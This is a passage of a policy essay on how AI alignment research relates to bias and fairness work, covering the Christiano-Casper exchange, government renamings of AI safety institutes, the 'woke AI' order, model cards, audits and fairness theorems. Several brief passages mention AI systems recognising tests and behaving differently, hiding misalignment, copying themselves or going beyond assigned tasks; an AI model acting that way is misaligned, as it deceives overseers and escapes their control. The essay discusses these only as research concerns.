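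A third reader thought hostility to alignment might sometimes be reasonable. If a few large companies build all the best systems, and alignment lets them decide exactly which opinions those systems promote, the public has reason to fear alignment as well as the companies. Someone who objects for this reason isn't confused about what "alignment" means. Christiano answered that people who dislike how AI strengthens their political opponents should oppose the development of AI, rather than hope that nobody can control it. This is sensible advice, but people angry at a chatbot may not follow it.

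### Casper's reply

Stephen Casper, who works mainly on interpretability, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected to the idea that preventing existential catastrophe is separate from near-term problems, in which he included self-driving cars, recommender systems and bias. He did not object to the warning itself.

He gave three reasons for alignment researchers to work on such problems. Harms short of extinction matter in themselves. Solving these problems would also produce tools and laws that people could adapt for greater dangers. And the work would win allies at a time when AI safety had an unnecessary number of critics, many of whom also wanted AI to go well.

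Casper, however, thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that alignment's failure to engage with near-term work was a greater threat to its reputation than inoffensive chatbots were. His evidence was several recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt that the AI safety community had dismissed them. That matches the complaints ethics researchers have made in public, but a few conversations aren't enough to tell which cause of hostility is larger. Casper was also writing before any government had acted against "woke" AI.

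Some commenters disagreed with him about which allies alignment researchers should seek. One argued that alignment researchers most need to influence the technology enthusiasts building AI. These enthusiasts see most near-term safety people as scolds and culture warriors, so looking different from them could help. Another agreed, called some worries about bias intellectually weak, and suggested putting less effort into good relations with near-term researchers.

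These two comments are much closer to dismissing bias work than anything Christiano wrote. They also depend on the assumption that engineers are the audience that matters. An engineer who scorns fairness research may like an alignment researcher who scorns it too, but a legislator who has spent years on discrimination law probably won't. The engineer will also eventually learn that the alignment researcher wants to delay his product.

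Christiano replied to Casper in the comments and agreed with his most important claims. He wrote that some near-term uses of alignment could plausibly be top priorities for altruists. But he wanted people to know the purpose of his own research, which was on ways to detect anomalies in how a model reaches its output. He said that readers who thought this work was meant to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices weird. If they liked it anyway, he would be gaining their support for reasons he considered "kind of dishonest". He also expected the regulations needed for catastrophic risk to look very different from those needed for discrimination.

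Casper asked why a tool that worked on a superintelligent system wouldn't work on a car. Christiano answered that an AI system might report what a person would say instead of what is true, or might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, and he didn't expect cars to have either problem. Casper still struggled to think of a tool that would find hidden misalignment but no other kind of fault. The later hiring experiments partly support him, because they tested ways of finding influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. But nothing suggests that those models recognised the tests, which was the case Christiano cared about.

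Christiano's reason for keeping a distance was therefore to describe his own work accurately. A researcher can say "this isn't what I do" without implying that the work isn't worth doing.

### Popes and Vikings

The best-known example of the backlash that Christiano predicted came in 2024, against the image generator in Google's Gemini, which sometimes changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google took the generator offline.

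Google had apparently tried to make the generator show a wider range of people, and the correction also affected requests where it made no sense. By Christiano's definition this was a failure of alignment, since the system did something its designers didn't want. Google treated the result as a mistake, but Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), treats it as intended. Without naming Google, the order describes a model that inaccurately depicted the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

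People did get angry at a product and blame somebody's politics for it, as Christiano expected, but there is much less evidence that they turned against alignment itself. The order never mentions alignment, and the White House guidance that implements it uses the word only in its everyday sense, for models that comply with the order's principles.

### "Safety" becomes "security" in Britain

The term "safety" has fared worse than "alignment". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025) explained in Fortune that the institute had originally focused on dangers such as chemical weapons and the loss of control of a superintelligent system, and partly on misinformation and bias. The article also quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisting that its focus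 had been on security "from the start".

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, defended the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was already dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. Unlike bias, loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

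Outside experts objected. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

Someone who wants alignment kept apart from bias work could call this a success, since the institute gave up a side interest and kept its main work. But it is not clear that working on bias had put the main work at risk. Kyle presented the new name as a way to help "unleash AI and grow the economy". A government with that aim had reason to find the word "safety" too cautious, regardless of the institute's views on bias.

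### Fairness and safety struck from the same list

In the United States, the government demoted work on AI bias and AI safety at the same time. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) recounts that in January 2025 Trump called for AI systems free of ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". In early March, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's partners a new agreement. According to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, the old agreement had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behavior in models. In the new one, NIST asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them.

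Biometric Update, a trade publication, goes further and reports that NIST told scientists to remove all references to these terms from their objectives. The other two accounts describe only changes to a list of skills. Either way, this is the best evidence for the fear of association, because officials who wanted to remove fairness also removed safety in the same edit.

It doesn't prove that they confused the two. They may have disliked "AI safety" because it suggested regulation, or because the Biden administration had set up the institute. But some critics do seem to have connected safety with policing speech. On March 7, ADF (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for all messages between the institute's staff and its partners that contained certain words, starting with "misinformation". The request shows only what the group suspected the staff had written.

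The government later renamed the institute itself, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop reports.

### What the "woke AI" order requires

Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and told an audience in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using "existential threat" in a different sense from the one alignment researchers usually intend. In its wider AI plan, the administration also told NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks, Brookings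 reports.

The order still gives the government a reason to care about bias, because its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex. Someone has to measure that discrimination, and a vendor can't assume its model will pass, since researchers have found models favouring different groups in different tests.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must obtain basic documents from every vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. They can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to praise a senator from one party, then a senator from the other, and compare the answers. The hiring studies made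 the same kind of comparison with names on résumés, so the administration has kept one of the main methods of bias research even though it has rejected much of the field's vocabulary.

A vendor may also satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. A commenter on Christiano's post had similarly proposed that OpenAI tell users whose preferences ChatGPT follows, so that angry users would blame OpenAI rather than the whole idea of steering a model.

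The order also makes alignment more valuable to vendors. A company can't promise a neutral model unless it can get the model to do what the company wants, which is alignment in Christiano's sense. The order supports his earlier argument that alignment serves whichever policy a developer chooses, though it may not reassure people who fear that governments will use alignment to impose their own politics.

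### Uneven enforcement

It is still unclear how strictly agencies will apply the rules. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined a complaint that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral. The complaint's examples included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. The government continued to expand its use of Grok.

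The dates support Hickok's point about contracts. xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025, would run until about March 2027. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House extends it. An agency that waited until the contract was up for extension could therefore leave Grok outside the rules for well over half the time they are in force.

In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its new contract clause. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law who thought the requirement had proved unworkable, reacted with "Hallelujah", which Will (2026) used as her title. The clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was glad to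 see the government test for bias but had no idea what that phrase covered.

The GSA clause became mandatory on October 19. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contracts that put the principles into effect, according to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

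### Whether distance gave any protection

These events can be interpreted in two ways. One is that avoiding bias work was prudent, because governments have punished the subject and anything close to it. The other is that avoiding it did little to protect alignment, because governments targeted "safety" for other reasons.

The British institute dropped bias and kept its work on loss of control. The American institute had encouraged research on discrimination, and its new agreement cut both "safety" and "fairness". These two cases are only weak evidence that alignment work is better protected when it keeps its distance from bias work, because the British institute also lost "safety" from its name and the two governments had different aims.

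Later events in the United States slightly favour the second reading. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the name of the institute's old consortium of partners, but it also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. (One of the other groups has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its listed topics are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models, so it is poor evidence that research on discrimination survived.) NIST has since planned a further group on monitoring and containing AI agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST will write voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or testing. Such incidents are among the things alignment researchers fear most.

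Another presidential order in 2026 invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, expected it to apply only to models that are much better at hacking than earlier ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

Officials took dangerous models seriously even while the campaign against "woke" AI continued. The models' growing ability to break into computers probably did more for alignment's standing than any choice of research topics. Someone who wants alignment to keep its distance from bias work could still answer that the work came back only after officials had dropped bias from it and called it security. Nothing that has happened so far rules that out.

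Avoiding work on bias doesn't keep anyone out of politics. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the president designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and GSA removed the company from its contract programmes. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) traces the dispute partly to Anthropic's objection to a condition allowing the government to use its models for any lawful purpose. A company that wants to limit how people use powerful AI will sometimes have to refuse a powerful customer, even if it has written little about discrimination.

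Better evidence could come from NIST's internal messages from early 2025, which might show whether officials removed "AI safety" because they associated it with fairness or with regulation. Alignment researchers had something to gain from distancing themselves from bias work only in the first case, since in the second officials would have removed the term anyway.

An experiment could test whether being associated with bias work damages alignment's reputation. Researchers would describe alignment to several thousand people in one of three ways: as training chatbots not to offend, as auditing a hiring model for bias, or as keeping AI agents under human control. Everyone would say how much public money the field deserves. If support was lower only among those who read about chatbots, companies' products would be the problem, and avoiding bias research wouldn't help. If reading about the audit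 reduced support just as much, avoiding bias research would look wiser. A fourth group could read about an audit that found bias against white applicants, to see whether people object to the subject or only to the group it seems to favour.

The researchers should also include people who care a lot about discrimination, and tell some of them that alignment researchers consider work on bias a distraction. Casper predicted that dismissing this work would lose alignment more supporters than inoffensive chatbots do. The commenters who wanted to distance alignment from bias work considered only the supporters they might gain by doing so.

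### Reputation and merit

Even if the experiment's results entirely favoured keeping alignment separate from bias work, they would give an alignment organisation a reason to leave bias out of its name and fundraising letters, but they wouldn't show whether studying biased models can reveal a flaw in safety training. Vaccines are also politically charged, and a survey of how people feel about a vaccine doesn't show whether it works.

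Smith's title makes the corresponding point for bias research, that it is science and not ideology. This is true of much of it. A conservative and a progressive who test whether a model rejects more applicants when their names sound black should get the same result. But whether a company ought to hire equal shares of each group depends on values, and researchers who present their answer as a technical result deserve some of the suspicion they meet. An alignment researcher who wants to avoid that argument can measure the gap in rejection rates and leave the choice of remedy to others, as Christiano did with sexual content and politics.

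If a researcher privately thinks the dialect and hiring studies are valuable but calls bias research useless to please engineers or politicians, they would be winning support in the way Christiano refused to. They would also be misleading the public about a smaller matter while asking it to trust alignment's warnings about extinction.

Bias researchers could use the same argument against alignment, which has its own embarrassing associations, such as the link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres drew. Avoiding research on loss of control for that reason might protect a bias researcher's career, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the danger is real.

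## What fairness research offers for governing more powerful AI

Bias research could help prevent a catastrophe even if it revealed nothing about deceptive agents, because a government that has learned to regulate biased AI systems may be better prepared to regulate dangerous ones. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose main concern is human extinction, made this argument on the Alignment Forum in November 2020.

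### How a public demand becomes a rule

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI companies to bring about or avoid some effect on society. "AI should be fair" is one such demand, and "AI should not lead to human extinction" is another. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments seldom impose a demand that looks technically impossible to meet.
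2. If nobody has worked on ways to meet it, companies can say that it is impossible.
3. Researchers who publish honest solutions, even partial ones, make that excuse harder to use.
4. Meeting one demand also makes the governance of AI in general look feasible, so governments can impose later demands more easily.

Suppose a legislature wants lenders to prove that their models treat applicants fairly. If researchers have already published methods that work, lenders can't credibly object that nobody could comply, as they could if the methods were ten years away.

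Critch also thought fairness research made computer scientists think about values that serve society as a whole, and about the people their inventions affect. He thought it might draw attention to unfair uses of power too, and he considered it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say.

He gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10, and called the scores entirely subjective. The five most relevant here include accountability research, which makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do; computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions; and preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want.

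| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch's neglect scores measure how far an area's technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary, regardless of how much attention the area gets. By this measure, fairness needed new researchers less in 2020 than in 2015, although he thought hardly anyone was studying it with society-wide safety in mind. A student choosing a topic in 2020 should have preferred accountability, which he rated as both more helpful and more neglected. His argument is stronger evidence that fairness research has been useful than that more people should do it.

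### Objections from other alignment researchers

The score of 1 surprised some readers, because many people consider preference learning central to alignment. Critch expected companies to fund it anyway, since it helps them make products and advertisements that people like. He also thought progress on it would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties.

Paul Christiano replied that alignment research reduces risk directly, because if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that the low score conflicts with Critch's own reasoning. Most governance demands are for a system with some vaguely described property, such as fairness. To meet a demand for fairness, developers have to work out which behavior counts as fair, train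 the system to behave that way and make sure it continues to in new situations. The training often relies on methods from preference learning. Shah's objection does not dispute the score for fairness, but it suggests that anyone who values fairness research for Critch's reasons should also value this part of alignment research.

Daniel Filan pointed out that making demands easier to impose is good only if the demands are good. Established companies can capture a regulator and get rules that mainly keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands. He still valued fairness research for getting the process started, and added that "when things are more fair, people fight less".

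Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted the second step. Such a company has to document how it develops and checks its products, and a regulator can audit the documents and keep a product off the market. A government could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any technical innovation, so it probably isn't held back by a lack of research.

He is right about demands for records and procedures, but Critch's argument works better for demands about how a model behaves. If nobody knows how to check whether a model is hiding its aims, for example, a regulator can't sensibly require a company to prove that its model isn't, however complete the company's records are.

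### Model cards

Bias researchers have developed several practices that governments might reuse. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record who collected the data, how, and which uses to avoid. The following year Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses. It also reports the model's accuracy separately for different groups, so that readers can see a high error rate for, say, older women even when the average is good.

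OpenAI has used the model card, a format designed by bias researchers, to report evidence about loss of control. When it published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019, it credited Mitchell and colleagues' paper as the inspiration. It called the much longer document for GPT-4 in 2023 a system card, and again acknowledged model cards as an inspiration. The GPT-4 document covered stereotypes and unequal quality of service, and also described tests by the Alignment Research Center of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, which it apparently couldn't.

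The connection extends to at least one law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may publish this information in a "system card or model card". The European Union's AI Act also requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, and some of it resembles a datasheet. But European law had long required technical files from makers of machinery and medical devices, so the resemblance doesn't show that lawmakers got the idea from bias research.

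This history partly fits Critch's argument, since researchers showed that companies could publish such documents, companies did so, and then a legislature wrote the practice into law. But a model card needs no new algorithm, so it is closer to the paperwork in Holtman's medical example than to a technical solution. California might also have passed a similar law without model cards.

A card also contains only what the company chooses to test and disclose. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe an index that rated companies' transparency on 100 indicators. No developer disclosed the effects of its main model once it was in use, which is what someone worried about either bias or loss of control would most want to know.

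### What outside audits changed

There is better evidence that audits change what companies do. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the face classifiers of the three companies named in Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit. All three had lowered their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

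Public embarrassment probably caused much of the improvement. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies might have been improving too.

Outside testers now examine some frontier models for dangerous abilities. Their work resembles a bias audit, but that alone doesn't show where AI companies got the idea, since banks, aircraft manufacturers and software companies had used outside inspectors for decades. Buolamwini could also test products that anyone could buy, whereas outside testers need the company's permission or a law requiring access to examine a frontier model before its release.

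### When two fair standards conflict

Even a government with excellent auditors has to decide what they should check. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. It reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were roughly correct.

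Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a tool like this usually can't be fair by both standards. Suppose a court uses one on 100 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people later rearrested | 40 | 16 |
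| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of rearrested people the tool catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of everyone else wrongly labelled | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

A judge can trust the label equally for both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to get it. Let *p* be the share of a group that is later rearrested, *t* the share of those people the tool catches and *v* the share of its high-risk labels that are right. The share of everyone else that it labels wrongly is then

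*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* has the higher *f*, unless the tool is never wrong when it labels someone high risk (*v* = 1) or catches nobody (*t* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical risk scores, where the exceptions are equal rates in the two groups and perfect prediction.

A more accurate tool can therefore reduce this conflict, because it wrongly labels fewer people in both groups. But as long as the tool makes errors, people have to choose which standard matters more, and even a superintelligent system can't make that choice for them unless they tell it whose interests to put first.

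The theorem applies to particular formulas and to groups with different rates, so it doesn't show that an AI system can't be aligned with people who disagree. People who disagree about abortion or free speech aren't arguing about a false positive rate. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is more relevant to disagreements like those. It shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest-sounding conditions in every case. Societies still hold elections, because they can accept a rule that sometimes fails one of the conditions.

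Neither theorem is about whether a system is deceiving its operator. People who disagree about bail also mostly agree that AI shouldn't kill them, and Filan noted that existential safety is a widely held value. They are more likely to disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI, and about who should decide.

### Whose values a system should follow

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a post about the safety community, lists criticism over "whose values" AI will follow as one kind of backlash the community has faced. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats that question as part of making a system safe. It calls for democratic deliberation, and for formal ways to dissent before, during and after developers commit to a set of values.

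Alignment theory itself provides a reason to care who takes part. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things a person cares about can eventually make her arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever its objective leaves out. At the workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof still works if each of the things she cares about matters to a different person instead.

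Suppose a city tells an AI system to divide 100 buses between two districts, and the system measures waiting times only in the first. It will keep moving buses out of the second district until none are left, leaving people there worse off than before.

Some audience members doubted that real systems meet the proof's assumptions, especially the assumption that the things people care about are independent. For example, if shops in the first district depend on workers from the second, a system that also measured the shops' income would leave some buses where they were. Even so, the argument gives the most direct theoretical link between bias and misalignment, because it shows that leaving a group out of an objective can be the same kind of mistake as leaving out any other value.

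Companies have begun to ask more people what rules their models should follow. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to rank possible answers. In one project, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules and proposed their own, and the researchers kept the rules that enough participants agreed on. A model trained on this public constitution performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's version, and was slightly less biased on the BBQ benchmark.

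Developers who keep only the rules that most people support may drop one that a small minority badly needs. Google DeepMind's researchers instead held focus groups with women and with members of three ethnic minorities, and got rules that differed from the ones developers had written. But it was still the researchers who turned the discussions into rules, and workshop participants questioned whether a leading AI company could give such a process democratic legitimacy.

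### Safety beyond the model

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, call for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. This approach examines an AI system together with the people, organisations and incentives around it. They noted that companies said they were investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

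Anyone who studied only the hospital algorithm's code would have missed the hospitals' wish to save money and the doctors' failure to correct the algorithm's choices. The Edinburgh Futures Institute draws a comparison with cars, saying that engineers can't design a safe one without people who know how much force different human bodies can withstand.

In Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf argues that our failure to prevent present harms such as algorithmic discrimination shows that we are poorly prepared to control greater AI risks. This is plausible where the same agencies would handle both, but success in one area doesn't always depend on success in another. The United States, for example, long failed to prevent racial discrimination in housing while it made air travel very safe.

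Lazar and Nelson go too far if they mean that a sociotechnical approach would be enough. Researchers can use it to explain why a company releases an agent too early, but not to determine whether the agent is lying. Their case is stronger if they mean that technical work isn't enough by itself, and some alignment researchers agree. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warns that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

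*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) concludes more broadly that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias, on its merits. An alignment researcher can accept this and still rank work on bias low, because the merits of an effort include the size of the harm it aims to prevent.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People who can't agree on which harm matters most may still want the same law. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. The parties agree on a specific policy and set aside their reasons for supporting it. Countries with incompatible philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

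A bias researcher may want outside auditors to check frontier models for discrimination, while an alignment researcher may want them to check for deception. Both can support a law that gives auditors access to the models. Stix and Maas suggest similar cooperation on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that people could misuse.

They also use history to argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a community of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These examples show the value of a united front, but the biologists and the missile experts seem to have largely shared their reasons, so their cases are weaker evidence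 than the human rights declaration that people can agree without shared reasons. The treaty also ended when the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle and work best as a temporary measure. The law on auditors' access might hold until the government had money for only one kind of test, and then the two researchers would argue about priorities again. Stix and Maas also warn against agreeing on principles so vague that they require nothing. For example, both researchers would happily sign a statement in favour of "responsible AI" that didn't require any company to change.

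### Compliance work that doesn't reduce catastrophic risk

An alignment researcher could reply that fairness rules mostly create paperwork. New York City, for instance, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8.

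Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers after the city began enforcing the law in 2023, and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. But even if every employer complied, the audits would not show whether an AI agent is deceptive. If a frontier company had to calculate such ratios before every release, its testers might have less time to look for sabotage. Large companies could also handle the extra work more easily than small ones, which is one way regulation can protect established firms.

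The reply is right about rules that require only a particular calculation. But a fairness law could also give auditors the right to examine a model before release, create a duty to report serious incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. These measures would help whether the problem was discrimination or an agent trying to escape control. Alignment researchers therefore have a reason to help draft fairness laws, even if they don't care much about fairness.

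This still doesn't establish Critch's fourth step, that meeting one demand makes later ones easier to impose. An unpopular first rule could have the opposite effect, and governments have already retreated from work on bias. Researchers could compare places that regulated biased AI early with similar places that didn't, and see which ones later passed stronger laws on catastrophic risk. They would have to account for the possibility that some legislatures are more willing to regulate technology in general.
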